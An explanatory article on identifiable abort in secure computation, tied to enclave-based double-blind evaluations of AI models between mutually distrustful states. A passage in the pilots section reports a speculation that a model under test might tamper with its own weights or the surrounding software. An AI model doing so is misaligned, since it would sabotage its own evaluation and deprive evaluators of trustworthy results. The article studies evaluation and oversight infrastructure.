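# Identifiable abort and the attribution of failed secure computations

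## What is a secure computation, and how can one fail?

A secure computation is a protocol that lets parties compute a result from their secret inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave the standard example, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth. If they had a friend they both trusted completely, each could tell the friend their wealth, and the friend would name the richer one and forget both figures. Secure computation aims for the same outcome without such a friend.

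Cryptographers also use the imagined friend, or trusted third party, to define security. A protocol is secure if a dishonest participant cannot learn or change anything that they could not have learned or changed with the trusted third party in place. In *Secure Multiparty Computation*, Lindell singles out two requirements. Privacy means that the parties learn only their own output, and correctness means that this output is right. Privacy does not hide what the output implies. For example, a millionaire with $10 million who learns that the other is richer knows that the other has more than $10 million.

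In the formal definitions, an adversary controls some of the parties. These parties are called corrupted, and the others, which follow the protocol, are called honest. In the mildest version, corrupted parties also follow the protocol, and the adversary only reads what they see. Analyzing failed runs requires a harsher version, in which corrupted parties may depart from the protocol in any way. Any party that departs from it counts as corrupted, whatever the reason.

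A small protocol with three parties shows how people can do without the friend and how the attempt can go wrong. Suppose their secret numbers are 20, 35 and 15, and they want to learn only the total. They count as if on a clock with 100 hours, where 100 becomes 0. Each party splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it on this clock, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. For example, 20 could become 61, 47 and 12, which add up to 120, or 20 on the clock. No party can work out another's number from the single piece it receives. Each party then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. If the announced sums are 24, 66 and 80, they add up to 170, which is 70 on the clock, the correct total.

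If one party never announces its sum, the other two can learn nothing about the total from the two sums they have. This is an abort, which means that the protocol run ends without every honest party receiving the result. The silent party may still learn the total by adding its own sum to the two it heard. In general, a two-party protocol cannot stop one party from learning the result and quitting before the other learns it. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* traces this limit to a 1986 proof by Cleve. Some protocols therefore provide only identifiable abort, which guarantees that after an abort all honest parties agree on at least one party that broke the protocol.

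That kind of agreement depends on how the parties communicate. In the example, the first party could announce 24 to one colleague and 25 to the other. The colleagues would then compute totals of 70 and 71, and comparing notes would give them only two conflicting accounts of what the first party said. A broadcast channel prevents this by delivering the same message to every party. With only two parties, broadcast adds nothing because each message has only one recipient.

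Whether a recipient can detect that a message was not sent also depends on the network's timing. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time limit. If the limit is ten seconds and a message has not arrived eleven seconds after it was due to be sent, the sender did not send it on time. In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually but with no limit on the delay, so the recipient can never be sure whether a message is late or was never sent.

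### Enclaves, attestation and the host

Protocols that rely on cryptography alone reduce performance, and the pilots that have tested AI models under mutual secrecy used special hardware, called enclaves, in place of the trusted friend. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a machine whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), enclaves are meant to protect customers from an untrustworthy provider of computing power. Such a provider could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

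Encryption deals with the first danger. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in working memory, so a technician who pulled out the memory modules would find only scrambled data. Because the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops, an enclave that stops in the middle of a job loses its working state.

The answer to the second danger is attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that says which code an enclave is running. It works in several steps:

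1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes, a random number that the customer has just supplied, and a public key that the enclave generated at start-up. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The public key ties the customer's encrypted connection to this particular enclave.
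4. The customer compares the hashes with those of software built from public source code, and sends data only if they match.

All of this depends on trusting the chip maker. Trask and colleagues say that a computing provider and a chip maker could break the guarantee only by colluding, and they accept that the lowest layers of the chip's own software cannot be inspected. Trusting the chip maker may be easy for a company renting servers, but it is harder for a state whose rival has legal power over that chip maker.

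With an enclave, the two millionaires don't need the friend. One of them launches it with open-source software, both check the signed hashes, each uploads a balance, and the enclave outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Their roles are equal except that one of them has to run the machine. The host is whoever controls the power, network and physical access for the machine containing the enclave. Trask and colleagues give the hosting party one special privilege, "the ability to turn off the enclave". This privilege doesn't threaten secrecy, since an enclave without power leaks nothing. But it matters a great deal to anyone who later wants to know why a run ended, because neither encryption nor attestation prevents the host from turning the machine off.

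### An evaluation between two states

Suppose State A owns an AI model and State B owns a secret test, such as a set of questions that measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon. State B will not share the questions because State A could train the model on them, and State A will not share the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because State B could copy the model. They agree to run the test in an enclave with eight GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, on a machine that State A hosts.

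The run lasts 24 hours and has four steps. First, the enclave starts, and both states check its signed attestation report and approve the code. Second, State A sends in the weights and State B sends in the questions, each over an encrypted connection. Third, the model answers the questions and the software scores the answers. Fourth, the enclave encrypts the score, sends it out, and shuts down.

Four kinds of event could end this run early. In a withdrawal, a party deliberately stops taking part. In a crash, a party's machine or software stops without the party intending it. In a partition, a network failure blocks messages between parties whose machines still work. In a hardware fault, a component physically fails. Each can happen at any of the four steps.

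| Step | Withdrawal by State A | Crash | Partition | Hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attest | Staff never forward the signed report | The enclave's operating system hangs at start-up | State B's random number never reaches the machine | One GPU does not start |
| Load | Staff switch the machine off during the upload | The loading program runs out of memory | The link drops in mid-upload | A memory module fails |
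| Run | Staff cut the power in hour 15 | A bug stops the scoring software | Progress messages stop, though the computation may go on | One GPU fails, and the other seven cannot continue without it |
| Release | Staff block the encrypted score | The software stops before it sends the score | The score finds no route to State B | The network card fails |

By the third step, the weights and the questions are both inside the enclave and the computation needs nothing more from State B, so a partition by itself interrupts only the progress messages. If the link comes back before the release, the run finishes normally. If the link is still down at hour 24, or if the states have programmed the enclave to stop when it loses contact, State B does not receive the result. Some hardware faults make the score wrong without stopping the run, and State B would then receive an answer that looks ordinary.

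State B can also withdraw, by refusing to approve the code or by stopping its upload partway, and its computers can crash. State A then waits for messages that do not come. But State A is next to the machine and can at least see whether the machine has power and its lights are on.

State B has much less information. It receives messages that it can check against the enclave's key, and then the messages stop. Suppose the enclave has been sending a progress message every minute and something goes wrong in hour 15. The last valid message will date from hour 15 whether an official in State A ordered the power cut, the software crashed, a cable broke, or a GPU burned out.

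State B may receive other signs of a failure, such as a closed connection, an error code from a router, a photograph of a burnt circuit board, or a phone call from an engineer. These all come from State A's equipment or staff, and State A could supply them as easily after deciding to stop the computation as after a real breakdown. The enclave's signature is the only evidence State A cannot forge, and whether an enclave can leave a signed record of its own stop depends on the hardware.

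Who receives the score affects State A's temptation to withdraw. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the parties agree in advance whether one or both of them will receive it. If both states do, State A can read its own copy first and block State B's if the number is embarrassing. If only State B does, State A has to decide without knowing the number, although it has presumably tested its own model and can guess. The second arrangement removes one motive for stopping at the last minute, but if no score arrives, State B sees the same thing under either arrangement.

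### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

No two states have publicly run an evaluation of this kind, but two sets of pilots have shown that the basic technology works between organisations on good terms.

The first took place in 2024 and involved the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the partners placed an enclave with an Nvidia H100, a GPU for AI work, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used OpenMined's program PySyft to submit and approve the code. They used public stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential tests. With everybody on one call, the partners needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the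 evaluation. Moving the data into the enclave, computing, and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The partners spent the rest reaching agreement, which is what they had set out to measure.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot fell short of its central aim because neither side had put a real secret at risk. Both sides did so in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions.

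There were two such evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing body, used unreleased prompts on dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues specify a machine in Google's cloud with a single H100, and estimate that the enclave reduces performance by less than 5%. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run and gave Google a confidential report. No score for the model was made public.

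Google's position was roughly that of State A in the example, since it owned the model and its cloud division ran the machine. But Google had a larger role in the checking than State A should have, because its own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI also could not inspect all of the model's code. The design lets a party redact proprietary code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave, but rewriting Gemini to fit that rule was too much work for the project. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

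Neither technical account mentions a failed or interrupted run or specifies what the parties should do after one. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence that failures are rare, because in 2024 one GPU worked for at most 71 seconds. The evaluation between State A and State B would use eight GPUs for 24 hours, almost ten thousand times as much GPU time. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step, which would add more parts that can break.

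They do discuss one kind of stop, in a speculation about more capable models. They suggest that if a model under test tried to tamper with its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt at once. But the hashing they describe happens as the software loads, so the machine would presumably have to measure its software again to catch a change in mid-run. Such a halt would also add a fifth cause to the four above. It is an awkward one because State B would most want to hear about a model that attacks its own test, yet would hear nothing unless the enclave managed to send a signed alarm before halting.

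The pilots involved partners who wanted the method to succeed: two companies, non-profit groups, an industry consortium, and government institutes from Britain and Singapore. Neither institute was testing a rival state's model. If the enclave had stopped responding in 2024, a participant could have asked what had happened and believed the answer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for less friendly conditions, which protects the data even if the model's owner and the auditor do not trust each other.

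## What does identifiable abort promise, and does a crash count as cheating?

Cryptographers define identifiable abort, like security in general, by comparing a real protocol with an ideal run. In the ideal run, the imagined trusted party does the computation and the adversary can make only a few harmful moves. Those allowed moves determine what honest parties can count on after a failure.

### The ideal run

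Cohen and Lindell (2017), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, set out the steps as follows:

1. Each honest party sends its input to the trusted party. The adversary chooses what the corrupted parties send, and may replace an input with an order to abort. Such an order must include the number of a corrupted party.
2. If the trusted party receives an order to abort, it tells every party that there is no result and passes on the number. The run ends before anyone has learned anything.
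3. Otherwise the trusted party computes the results and gives the corrupted parties theirs first.
4. The adversary looks at these results. It then either lets the run continue or orders an abort, again with the number of a corrupted party.
5. If the run continues, the honest parties receive their results. If not, they all receive the same number and no result.

Step 3 lets the adversary go before the honest parties. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) explains that the ideal run includes early quitting because protocols cannot prevent it without an honest majority.

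The comparison with a real protocol covers the honest parties' outputs together with everything the adversary has learned. For every adversary that attacks the real protocol, there must be an adversary for the ideal run, called a simulator, that produces outcomes no efficient test can tell apart from the real ones, except with negligible probability. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows, where n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys.

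The trusted party in this ideal run never passes on the number of an honest party. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas make this a rule in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, where the trusted party ignores any order to abort that names an honest party. A real run has no trusted party that knows who is corrupted, so a protocol has to achieve the same effect with cryptographic proofs.

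Suppose the adversary controls only the third of the three parties adding 20, 35 and 15. In the ideal run, it can learn the total of 70, order an abort, and withhold the total from the other two. But the order must identify a corrupted party by number, and 3 is the only number available, so both honest parties learn that party 3 is to blame.

Suppose the adversary controls the second and third parties, so it can attach either number. The definition would allow a protocol in which the third party stops sending messages and the first party, the only honest one, ends up with the number 2. The accusation is true because the second party is corrupted, but the second party is blamed for what the third party did. In a larger group, a state could use this to shift blame onto a contractor that works for it.

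### Four kinds of abort

Many protocols give the honest parties less than this. In *Minimizing Setup in Broadcast-Optimal Two Round MPC*, Damgård, Ravi and colleagues define four kinds of abort, including selective identifiable abort, which they introduced.

| Kind of abort | Which honest parties get the result? | What does an honest party without the result know? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Perhaps some and not others | Somebody misbehaved |
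| Selective identifiable | Perhaps some and not others | One corrupted party, though other honest parties may have identified a different one |
| Unanimous | All or none | Somebody misbehaved, and no honest party has the result |
| Identifiable | All or none | One corrupted party, which every honest party has identified, and no honest party has the result |

A protocol with identifiable abort also meets the other three definitions. Selective identifiable abort and unanimous abort do not imply each other. Unanimous abort guarantees that the honest parties agree on whether to abort, but it need not identify a corrupted party. Selective identifiable abort guarantees that any honest party that aborts identifies a corrupted party, but other honest parties may still receive output.

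Accusations can be useful even when the honest parties don't agree on whom to accuse, since honest parties never accuse each other. Suppose at most two of five parties are corrupted. An honest party can then have at most two accusers, so a party with three accusers must be corrupted. One run may not produce three accusers, but Damgård and colleagues point out that the parties can add up their accusations over several runs. Two parties cannot identify a cheater this way, because each has only one possible accuser.

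Cohen and Lindell prove that no general method can provide identifiable abort, in which all honest parties name the same party, if a third or more of the parties may be corrupted and the parties have neither a broadcast channel nor keys set up in advance. If such a method existed, the parties could use it to build a broadcast channel. They would run a protocol that passes one party's message to everyone, exclude the identified party whenever a run aborted, and try again until the message got through. Other researchers had already proved that broadcast is impossible under those conditions.

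### What a name leaves out

A protocol with identifiable abort may end without giving the honest parties a result. The corrupted parties may still get theirs, because the adversary can read its output before ordering the abort.

In some settings, the honest parties can use the identity of the corrupted party to get a result. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for groups with an honest majority. The parties compute the result in pieces, split among them so that no minority can read it. If the run aborts, the corrupted parties have learned nothing, and the others exclude the party they have identified and start again. With at most t corrupted parties, they succeed by run t + 1. This method requires that the remaining parties can do the computation without the excluded one, so it doesn't help if State B excludes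 State A from the evaluation and leaves no model to test.

The definition also guarantees the identification of only one corrupted party per abort. An adversary that controls four parties can let one be identified in each run and keep the others hidden. A corrupted party whose misbehaviour does not cause an abort may never be identified.

The honest parties learn nothing about the motive. They receive the same number whether party 3 sabotaged the run or disconnected by accident. Damgård and colleagues note that among reliable parties with well-protected systems, a technical error may be much more likely than an attack. In that case, knowing which party failed helps engineers find the error. The parties need other evidence to decide whether to treat the output as an accusation or a fault report.

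The parties also have to decide what to do about a cheater they have identified. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, give an example in which several parties jointly produce digital signatures. If one of them cheats, the current attempt fails and the others learn who cheated, but the cheater may still take part in later attempts. Otherwise a single cheater could permanently prevent the rest from signing with the same key. The paper also mentions that small, closed groups can sometimes manage without a protocol that identifies the cheater, because the members can investigate a failure by other means. Two states are a small group, but an investigation would require one of them to admit the other's inspectors.

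### Stopping and cheating

Under the definition so far, a party whose machine crashes halfway counts as corrupted, and the others may identify it. In Aumann and Lindell's notation, the honest parties then output "abort_i", where i is the party's number. This output means only that party i ended the run. Aumann and Lindell added a second output, "corrupted_i", for something more serious.

They were studying covert adversaries, which are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. They thought this described many businesses, as well as political and diplomatic settings in which exposure is embarrassing. If parties fear exposure, more efficient protocols may be good enough. Cheating can succeed in such a protocol, but the honest parties catch it with at least a fixed probability, ε.

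The ideal run therefore also lets the adversary tell the trusted party that party i will cheat. With probability ε, the trusted party then sends "corrupted_i" to all the honest parties. Otherwise, it gives the adversary their secret inputs and lets the adversary choose the results they receive. So "abort_i" means that party i stopped the run and at worst kept the result to itself, while "corrupted_i" means that the others caught party i trying to steal their inputs or falsify their results.

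Because the accusation is so serious, Aumann and Lindell require detection accuracy, meaning that for any two honest parties j and k, the probability that j outputs "corrupted_k" is negligible. They consider this crucial because otherwise a party that had cheated could blame an anomaly in the protocol. They also require all honest parties to identify the same cheater, since nobody can punish a party if the accusers disagree.

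Detection accuracy protects only parties that finish the protocol. If party k's computer crashes, the other party may output "corrupted_k" without violating the definition. Aumann and Lindell admit that this is arguably undesirable, and that crashes "may not even be that rare". Their basic definition allows it, but they also offer a stronger one, non-halting detection accuracy.

The stronger definition uses the notion of a fail-stop party, which sends only correct messages but may stop early. A protocol has non-halting detection accuracy if it is detection accurate and an honest party outputs "corrupted_k" about a fail-stop party k with only negligible probability. At worst, honest parties then output "abort_k" about a party that only stops early.

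This clears a crashed machine of cheating, but also a party that withdraws deliberately. Whether a party is fail-stop depends on the messages it sends, not on its reasons. In Cohen and Lindell's version, the adversary orders the party to halt. Conversely, a machine that sends an incorrect message because of a faulty memory chip is no longer fail-stop, and the others may output "corrupted_k" even though nobody intended any harm.

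### What it costs to excuse a stop

Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol shows why a designer might want to treat a stop as cheating. Suppose party 1 prepares ten garbled circuits, which are encrypted copies of the computation that party 2 can run without seeing party 1's input. Party 2 picks one copy at random to run and asks party 1 to open the other nine for inspection. If party 1 has tampered with one copy, there is a 90% chance that it is among the nine.

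But party 1 hears the request before it opens anything. If party 2 has asked for the bad copy, party 1 can stop and say that its computer crashed. If a stop never counts as cheating, party 1 succeeds in one run out of ten, appears to crash in the other nine, and is never caught. The basic protocol therefore has to count such a stop as cheating.

Aumann and Lindell fix this with oblivious transfer, in which a receiver takes one of several messages from a sender, who does not learn which. Party 1 prepares ten packages. Each package opens a different set of nine copies and contains what party 2 needs to run the tenth. Party 2 takes one package at random. Party 1 can still stop before the transfer, but gains nothing by doing so. If it goes ahead, party 2 has a 90% chance of finding the tampered copy, and party 1 can no longer prevent that by stopping. Party 2 can therefore safely treat every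 stop as a mere abort.

The repair adds one oblivious transfer and replaces all the transfers in the original protocol with versions that withstand any kind of cheating. Aumann and Lindell warn that non-halting detection accuracy may be too inefficient to be practical in general. They consider the overhead modest for their own protocol because an efficient oblivious transfer was already available.

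Asharov and Orlandi built on this repaired version in *Calling out Cheaters* because they wanted to give honest parties a certificate of cheating to show a judge. If a cheater can stop after receiving the request, it can avoid sending the incriminating message, and the honest party can suspect cheating but has no certificate to prove it.

The repair works because party 1 never knows that stopping will benefit it. Giving the score only to State B works for the same reason.

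### Is a crash a good excuse?

Aumann and Lindell also argue that honest parties lose little under the basic definition, because they can recover from a crash if they keep a record on disk. The procedure is simple:

1. Before the run, the party saves its input and all the random numbers it will use.
2. Before it sends any message, it saves the messages it has received up to that point.
3. After a crash, it restarts the machine and repeats its calculations from the record. The same input, random numbers and incoming messages always produce the same next message, so it can carry on from where it stopped.
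4. If the machine crashed before saving the latest message, the party asks the sender to send it again.

Recording the random numbers matters as much as recording the input. In the addition example, the first party split its 20 into 61, 47 and 12. Suppose it kept 61, sent 47 to the second party, and crashed before it could send 12 to the third. Without a record, it might split 20 again into 5, 80 and 35, keep 5, and send 35 to the third party. The parties would then use 5, 47 and 35, which add up to 87, and compute a total of 37 instead of 70. With a record, the first party would send 12 and the total would be correct.

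Aumann and Lindell conclude that honest parties "cannot truly hide behind the excuse that their machine crashed", since a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical point of the protocol would be highly suspicious.

This works well for the most ordinary failures. After a power cut, a frozen operating system or a program running out of memory, the disk is usually intact and the party can return. A software bug is harder to recover from, since repeating the same calculation may trigger it again. But engineers can fix the program and resume from the record, because the protocol determines what the next message should be.

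A crash and a withdrawal look identical at first, but a party that has only crashed can come back, and the other side can observe whether it does. If the party had agreed to keep a record and had enough time to restart, it owes its partner an explanation for staying away. Coming back proves less, because a state could also stop deliberately, think for an hour and return claiming to have crashed.

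Destroyed hardware is a harder case. A fire or power surge can ruin a computer and its disk together, so a party could plausibly lose both. The parties could agree to keep a second copy of the record in another building, which would make this excuse much less plausible. The copy would need good protection because it would contain the party's secret input.

The timing of a crash may be better evidence, but only if the run has a critical point. A crash at a random moment in a 24-hour run has a 1 in 1,440 chance of falling in the final minute, just before the score is released. A crash in hour 15 doesn't coincide with any such point.

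The argument does not cover a lost link. In that case the machine has not crashed and its record is complete, but its messages do not arrive. By default, Aumann and Lindell assume a synchronous network, where this cannot happen. On a real network, the party can resend its message once the link is back, if the other side is still waiting.

The deadline determines whether the honest parties are still waiting when a crashed party returns. If the limit is ten seconds and a restart takes five minutes, they will have identified the crashed party long before it returns, however good its record. A limit of one hour would leave time for a restart, but it would also let any party delay every step by an hour and give a party considering withdrawal an extra hour to decide.

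In long computations, the wait for a crashed party to recover must be even longer. A party that crashes in hour 15 may have to repeat 15 hours of work if it has saved its input, random numbers and messages but no intermediate results. Recovery is harder still with an enclave, which loses its working state when it stops unless its software has stored a copy that a restarted enclave can decrypt.

### From an unnamed feature to a field of study

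The property is older than its name. In 1987, *How to Play Any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed how a group with an honest majority could compute anything securely. Before the computation, each party distributes its input in pieces so that any majority, but no minority, can reconstruct it. During the computation, each party must prove that every message it sends is the one an honest party would have sent, without revealing its secrets. A malicious party can then do little except stop. If it does, the others reconstruct its input and random numbers and compute its remaining messages for it. To do this, they need to know which party has stopped, but the paper does not treat this knowledge as a goal in itself.

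Without an honest majority, the other parties cannot finish the work of one that stops. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, a web page by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson about the same result, says that in this case dishonest players can suspend the run "while being detected as bad", which is close to identifiable abort.

Goldreich's 2004 textbook nevertheless defined security so that honest parties learned only that there was no result. Aumann and Lindell changed this by adding "abort_i" to their ideal run. They remarked that most multiparty protocols, including the one from 1987, already met the stricter requirement, although a protocol by Goldwasser and Lindell did not. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues credit Aumann and Lindell with the first explicit recognition of the property. It has also had other names, such as "security with abort and cheat detection" in Beimel, Omri and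 Orlov's *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2018).

In 2014, Ishai and colleagues began what they called a systematic study of identifiable abort. Fast protocols that could withstand a dishonest majority already existed, but a single party could make them fail repeatedly without anyone being able to accuse it. Ishai and colleagues wanted to discourage such sabotage and to let the honest parties exclude the culprit and start again. For that purpose, it hardly matters why a party made the protocol stop, since a group benefits from excluding a member whose machine keeps crashing as much as from excluding a saboteur.

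## How does a protocol work out who cheated?

In a real run, the honest parties have only the messages they received, and a wrong message can look just like a right one. When three parties add 20, 35 and 15, the first party should announce the sum 24. If it announces 25 to everyone, the parties compute a total of 71 instead of 70, and the others cannot tell from the number 25 that it is wrong. To identify the first party as the cheater, they have to find out what it should have announced without learning its secret number.

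### Proving every message correct

The oldest method comes from the 1987 paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. It uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. A party fixes a value now and can reveal it later, but nobody can read it before then and the party cannot change it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues outline the method in three steps:

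1. Each party commits to its input.
2. The parties toss coins together, which gives each of them a committed list of random numbers called its random tape. Only the owner can read the tape, and even the owner could not choose it.
3. The parties run the original protocol over a broadcast channel. With every message, the sender proves in zero knowledge that this is the message the protocol prescribes, given the sender's input, its random tape and the earlier messages.

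All honest parties see the same messages and check the same proofs, so they reject the same message and identify the same sender. Nobody can frame an honest party, because it can always produce a valid proof.

Ishai and colleagues use a kind of zero-knowledge proof in which the prover simulates a group of servers. Before the run, a dealer splits the prover's secret into shares for these servers and signs each share. To prove that a message is correct, the prover simulates the servers checking it together and commits to a full record of what each server did. The other parties then pick fewer than a third of the servers at random, and the prover opens those servers' records. The other parties check the signatures and confirm that the opened records agree on what those servers sent to and received from each other.

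The opened records reveal nothing about the secret because they contain too few shares to determine it. A prover that falsified only a few records would fail, because the servers' joint check still gives the right answer when fewer than a third of the servers misbehave, while one that falsified many would almost certainly have to open two records that contradict each other.

The 1987 method is inefficient because the proofs usually have to cover the cryptography itself. If a message contains an encrypted number, the sender has to prove that it carried out every step of the encryption correctly. Baum, Orsini and colleagues, in *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (2020), consider such protocols impractical. The parties also have to produce the proofs in every run, even when everyone is honest.

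### Replaying a failed run

A cheaper approach is to look for the cheater only after something has gone wrong. Ishai and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. Each party commits to its random tape.
2. The parties run a fast protocol that detects cheating but does not identify the cheater.
3. If the run aborts, every party opens its commitment.
4. Everyone recalculates what each party should have sent. The first party whose real message differs from the calculated one is the cheater.

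This works for the same reason that a crashed party can resume from a record on disk.

Suppose the first party in the addition example committed to splitting its 20 into 61, 47 and 12, but sent the second party 48 instead of 47. Once the first party opens its tape, everyone can see that it should have sent 47. But they also need to agree that it sent 48, since the second party could have received 47 and lied. Ishai and colleagues solve this by broadcasting every message in encrypted form, so that everyone holds the same record. In *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (2023), Baum, Melissaris and colleagues instead have the sender sign each private message, so that nobody can alter a message and attribute it to the sender.

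*TAPAS* (2026), which describes a system where two servers add up data from many clients, adds signatures for a similar reason. In earlier systems of this kind, a malicious server could shut out honest clients by falsely reporting a failure, and no one could identify the server responsible. With signatures, every abort comes with evidence against a particular client or server. If a client cheated, the servers can exclude it and start again.

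Replaying a run exposes secrets, because the opened tape also shows that the first party's secret number was 20. Parties can therefore replay a run safely only if they have not yet used their inputs. Many fast protocols begin with such a phase, in which the parties jointly produce related random numbers that speed up the later computation. If this phase fails, they can reveal all the random numbers, throw them away and start again.

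Even random numbers can become sensitive once the output is known. Suppose a group signs a document with a secret key, 10, hidden by a random mask, 3. In a much simplified version of the signature formula that Cohen and colleagues use, the group publishes 3 × (4 + 2 × 10) = 72, where everyone knows the 4 and the 2. Revealing the mask does no harm before the group publishes 72, but afterwards anyone who learns the mask can divide 72 by 3, subtract 4 and divide by 2 to get the key.

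The same problem arises in security proofs, even where nobody knows of an attack. A proof needs a simulator that can imitate the honest parties without knowing their secrets. If the adversary sees its output and then forces an abort, the simulator has to reveal random tapes for the honest parties. Those tapes must be consistent with both the messages the simulator has already invented and an output it did not know when it invented them. For many protocols, no one knows how to produce such tapes.

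### Signing the shares of the result

Ishai and colleagues get around this by delaying the output. The fast protocol computes signed shares of the result, rather than the result itself, and gives one to each party. On a clock with 101 hours, for example, the total of 70 could be split into 50, 90 and 31, which add up to 171, or 70 on the clock. Anyone missing even one share learns nothing about the total.

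If the run aborts before the parties exchange these shares, nobody has seen the result, so the parties can open their random tapes and look for the cheater. If the run reaches the exchange, each party broadcasts its share and signature. A third party that broadcasts 32 instead of 31 cannot produce a matching signature, so everyone identifies it and nobody has to open a tape. A corrupted third party can still learn the total and withhold its own share, but the others then identify it.

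For their proof, Ishai and colleagues needed a particularly strong kind of oblivious transfer, which stays secure even if the adversary decides during the run whom to corrupt. Protocols often need millions of oblivious transfers, so designers usually start with a small number that require heavy computation and extend them into a large number that require little. Baum, Orsini and colleagues point out that this is impossible for the stronger kind under standard assumptions. They avoided the problem by having the parties carry out the computation twice in parallel, once on shares and once on committed values, and then compare the two.

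### Tags that only one party can check

During the main computation, the parties exchange huge numbers of shares, and signing every one inside the computation would be slow. Many protocols use simpler tags. One party holds a share x and a tag M, and another holds a key made up of two numbers, Δ and K. The numbers satisfy

M = Δ · x + K.

Suppose party 1 holds the share 20 and the tag 44 on the clock with 101 hours, and party 2 holds the key (7, 5). The tag is correct because 7 × 20 + 5 = 145, which is 44 on the clock. Party 2 learns nothing about the share from its key, because both numbers in the key were chosen at random. Party 1 cannot work out the key either, because for each of the 101 possible values of Δ, exactly one value of K fits its share and tag.

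The parties can also add shares and their tags without exchanging any messages. If party 1 has another share, 3, with the tag 31 under the key (7, 10), it can add the shares to get 23 and add the tags to get 75. Party 2 adds the second numbers of its keys to get the new key (7, 15). The new tag is correct, because 7 × 23 + 15 = 176, which is 75 on the clock.

Suppose party 1 cheats and announces 21 instead of 20, still with the tag 44. Party 2 calculates 7 × 21 + 5 = 152, which is 51 on the clock, and rejects the message. To get 21 accepted, party 1 would have to send the tag 51, and without knowing Δ it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing that tag. Real protocols use numbers so large that the chance is negligible.

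So party 2 knows that party 1 cheated. But party 3 has seen only the numbers 21 and 44 and heard party 2 reject them. There are two possible explanations:

- The key is (7, 5), and party 1 cheated.
- The key is (7, 99), and party 2 is lying. In that case party 1's message was correct, because 7 × 21 + 99 = 246, which is 44 on the clock.

Party 3 has never seen the key, so it cannot tell which explanation is true. Asking party 2 to publish the key does not help, because a lying party 2 whose real key was (7, 99) could publish (7, 5), just as an honest party 2 would.

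Party 3 can settle the dispute if party 2 committed to its key before the message arrived. Party 2 opens the commitment, and everyone repeats the calculation. If the committed key is (7, 5), everyone gets 51 and identifies party 1. If it is (7, 99), everyone gets 44 and identifies party 2. If party 2 refuses to open the commitment, everyone identifies party 2.

Opening the key shows the other parties how party 2 checks tags, but reveals nothing about party 1's remaining shares. Party 1 could now forge any tag for party 2, so the parties have to stop using that key, but this matters little because the run has already failed.

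Party 2 could still cheat by committing to a false key from the start, such as (7, 6). When an honest party 1 later sent 20 with the tag 44, everyone would calculate 7 × 20 + 6 = 146, or 45 on the clock, and blame party 1. The parties therefore have to tie the commitment to the step that produced the tag.

Baum and colleagues identify the cheater using random tapes. Party 2 commits to its tape before the parties generate the tags, and both parties sign their messages during this step. After a rejection, party 2 opens its tape and all the messages it received, and the others recalculate its key. Party 1 does not have to open its own tape, which would expose its shares. If party 1 complains, the others send it their evidence privately, and it publishes only the part that incriminates the cheater.

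### Why secrets shared by pairs are not enough

The commitment in the tag example settled the dispute because party 2 could not change its contents. But commitments made with ordinary cryptography depend on limits to computing power. With unlimited power, party 2 could find a way to open the same commitment as (7, 99) instead of (7, 5).

Cryptographers call a protocol information-theoretic if it is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The tags meet this standard, since party 1 can only guess. Party 2 could not replace the commitment by privately giving party 3 a copy of the key. Party 3 would not know whether the copy was genuine, because only parties 1 and 2 took part in the setup that produced the tag. And if party 3 were corrupted, it could pass the key to party 1, which could then forge tags.

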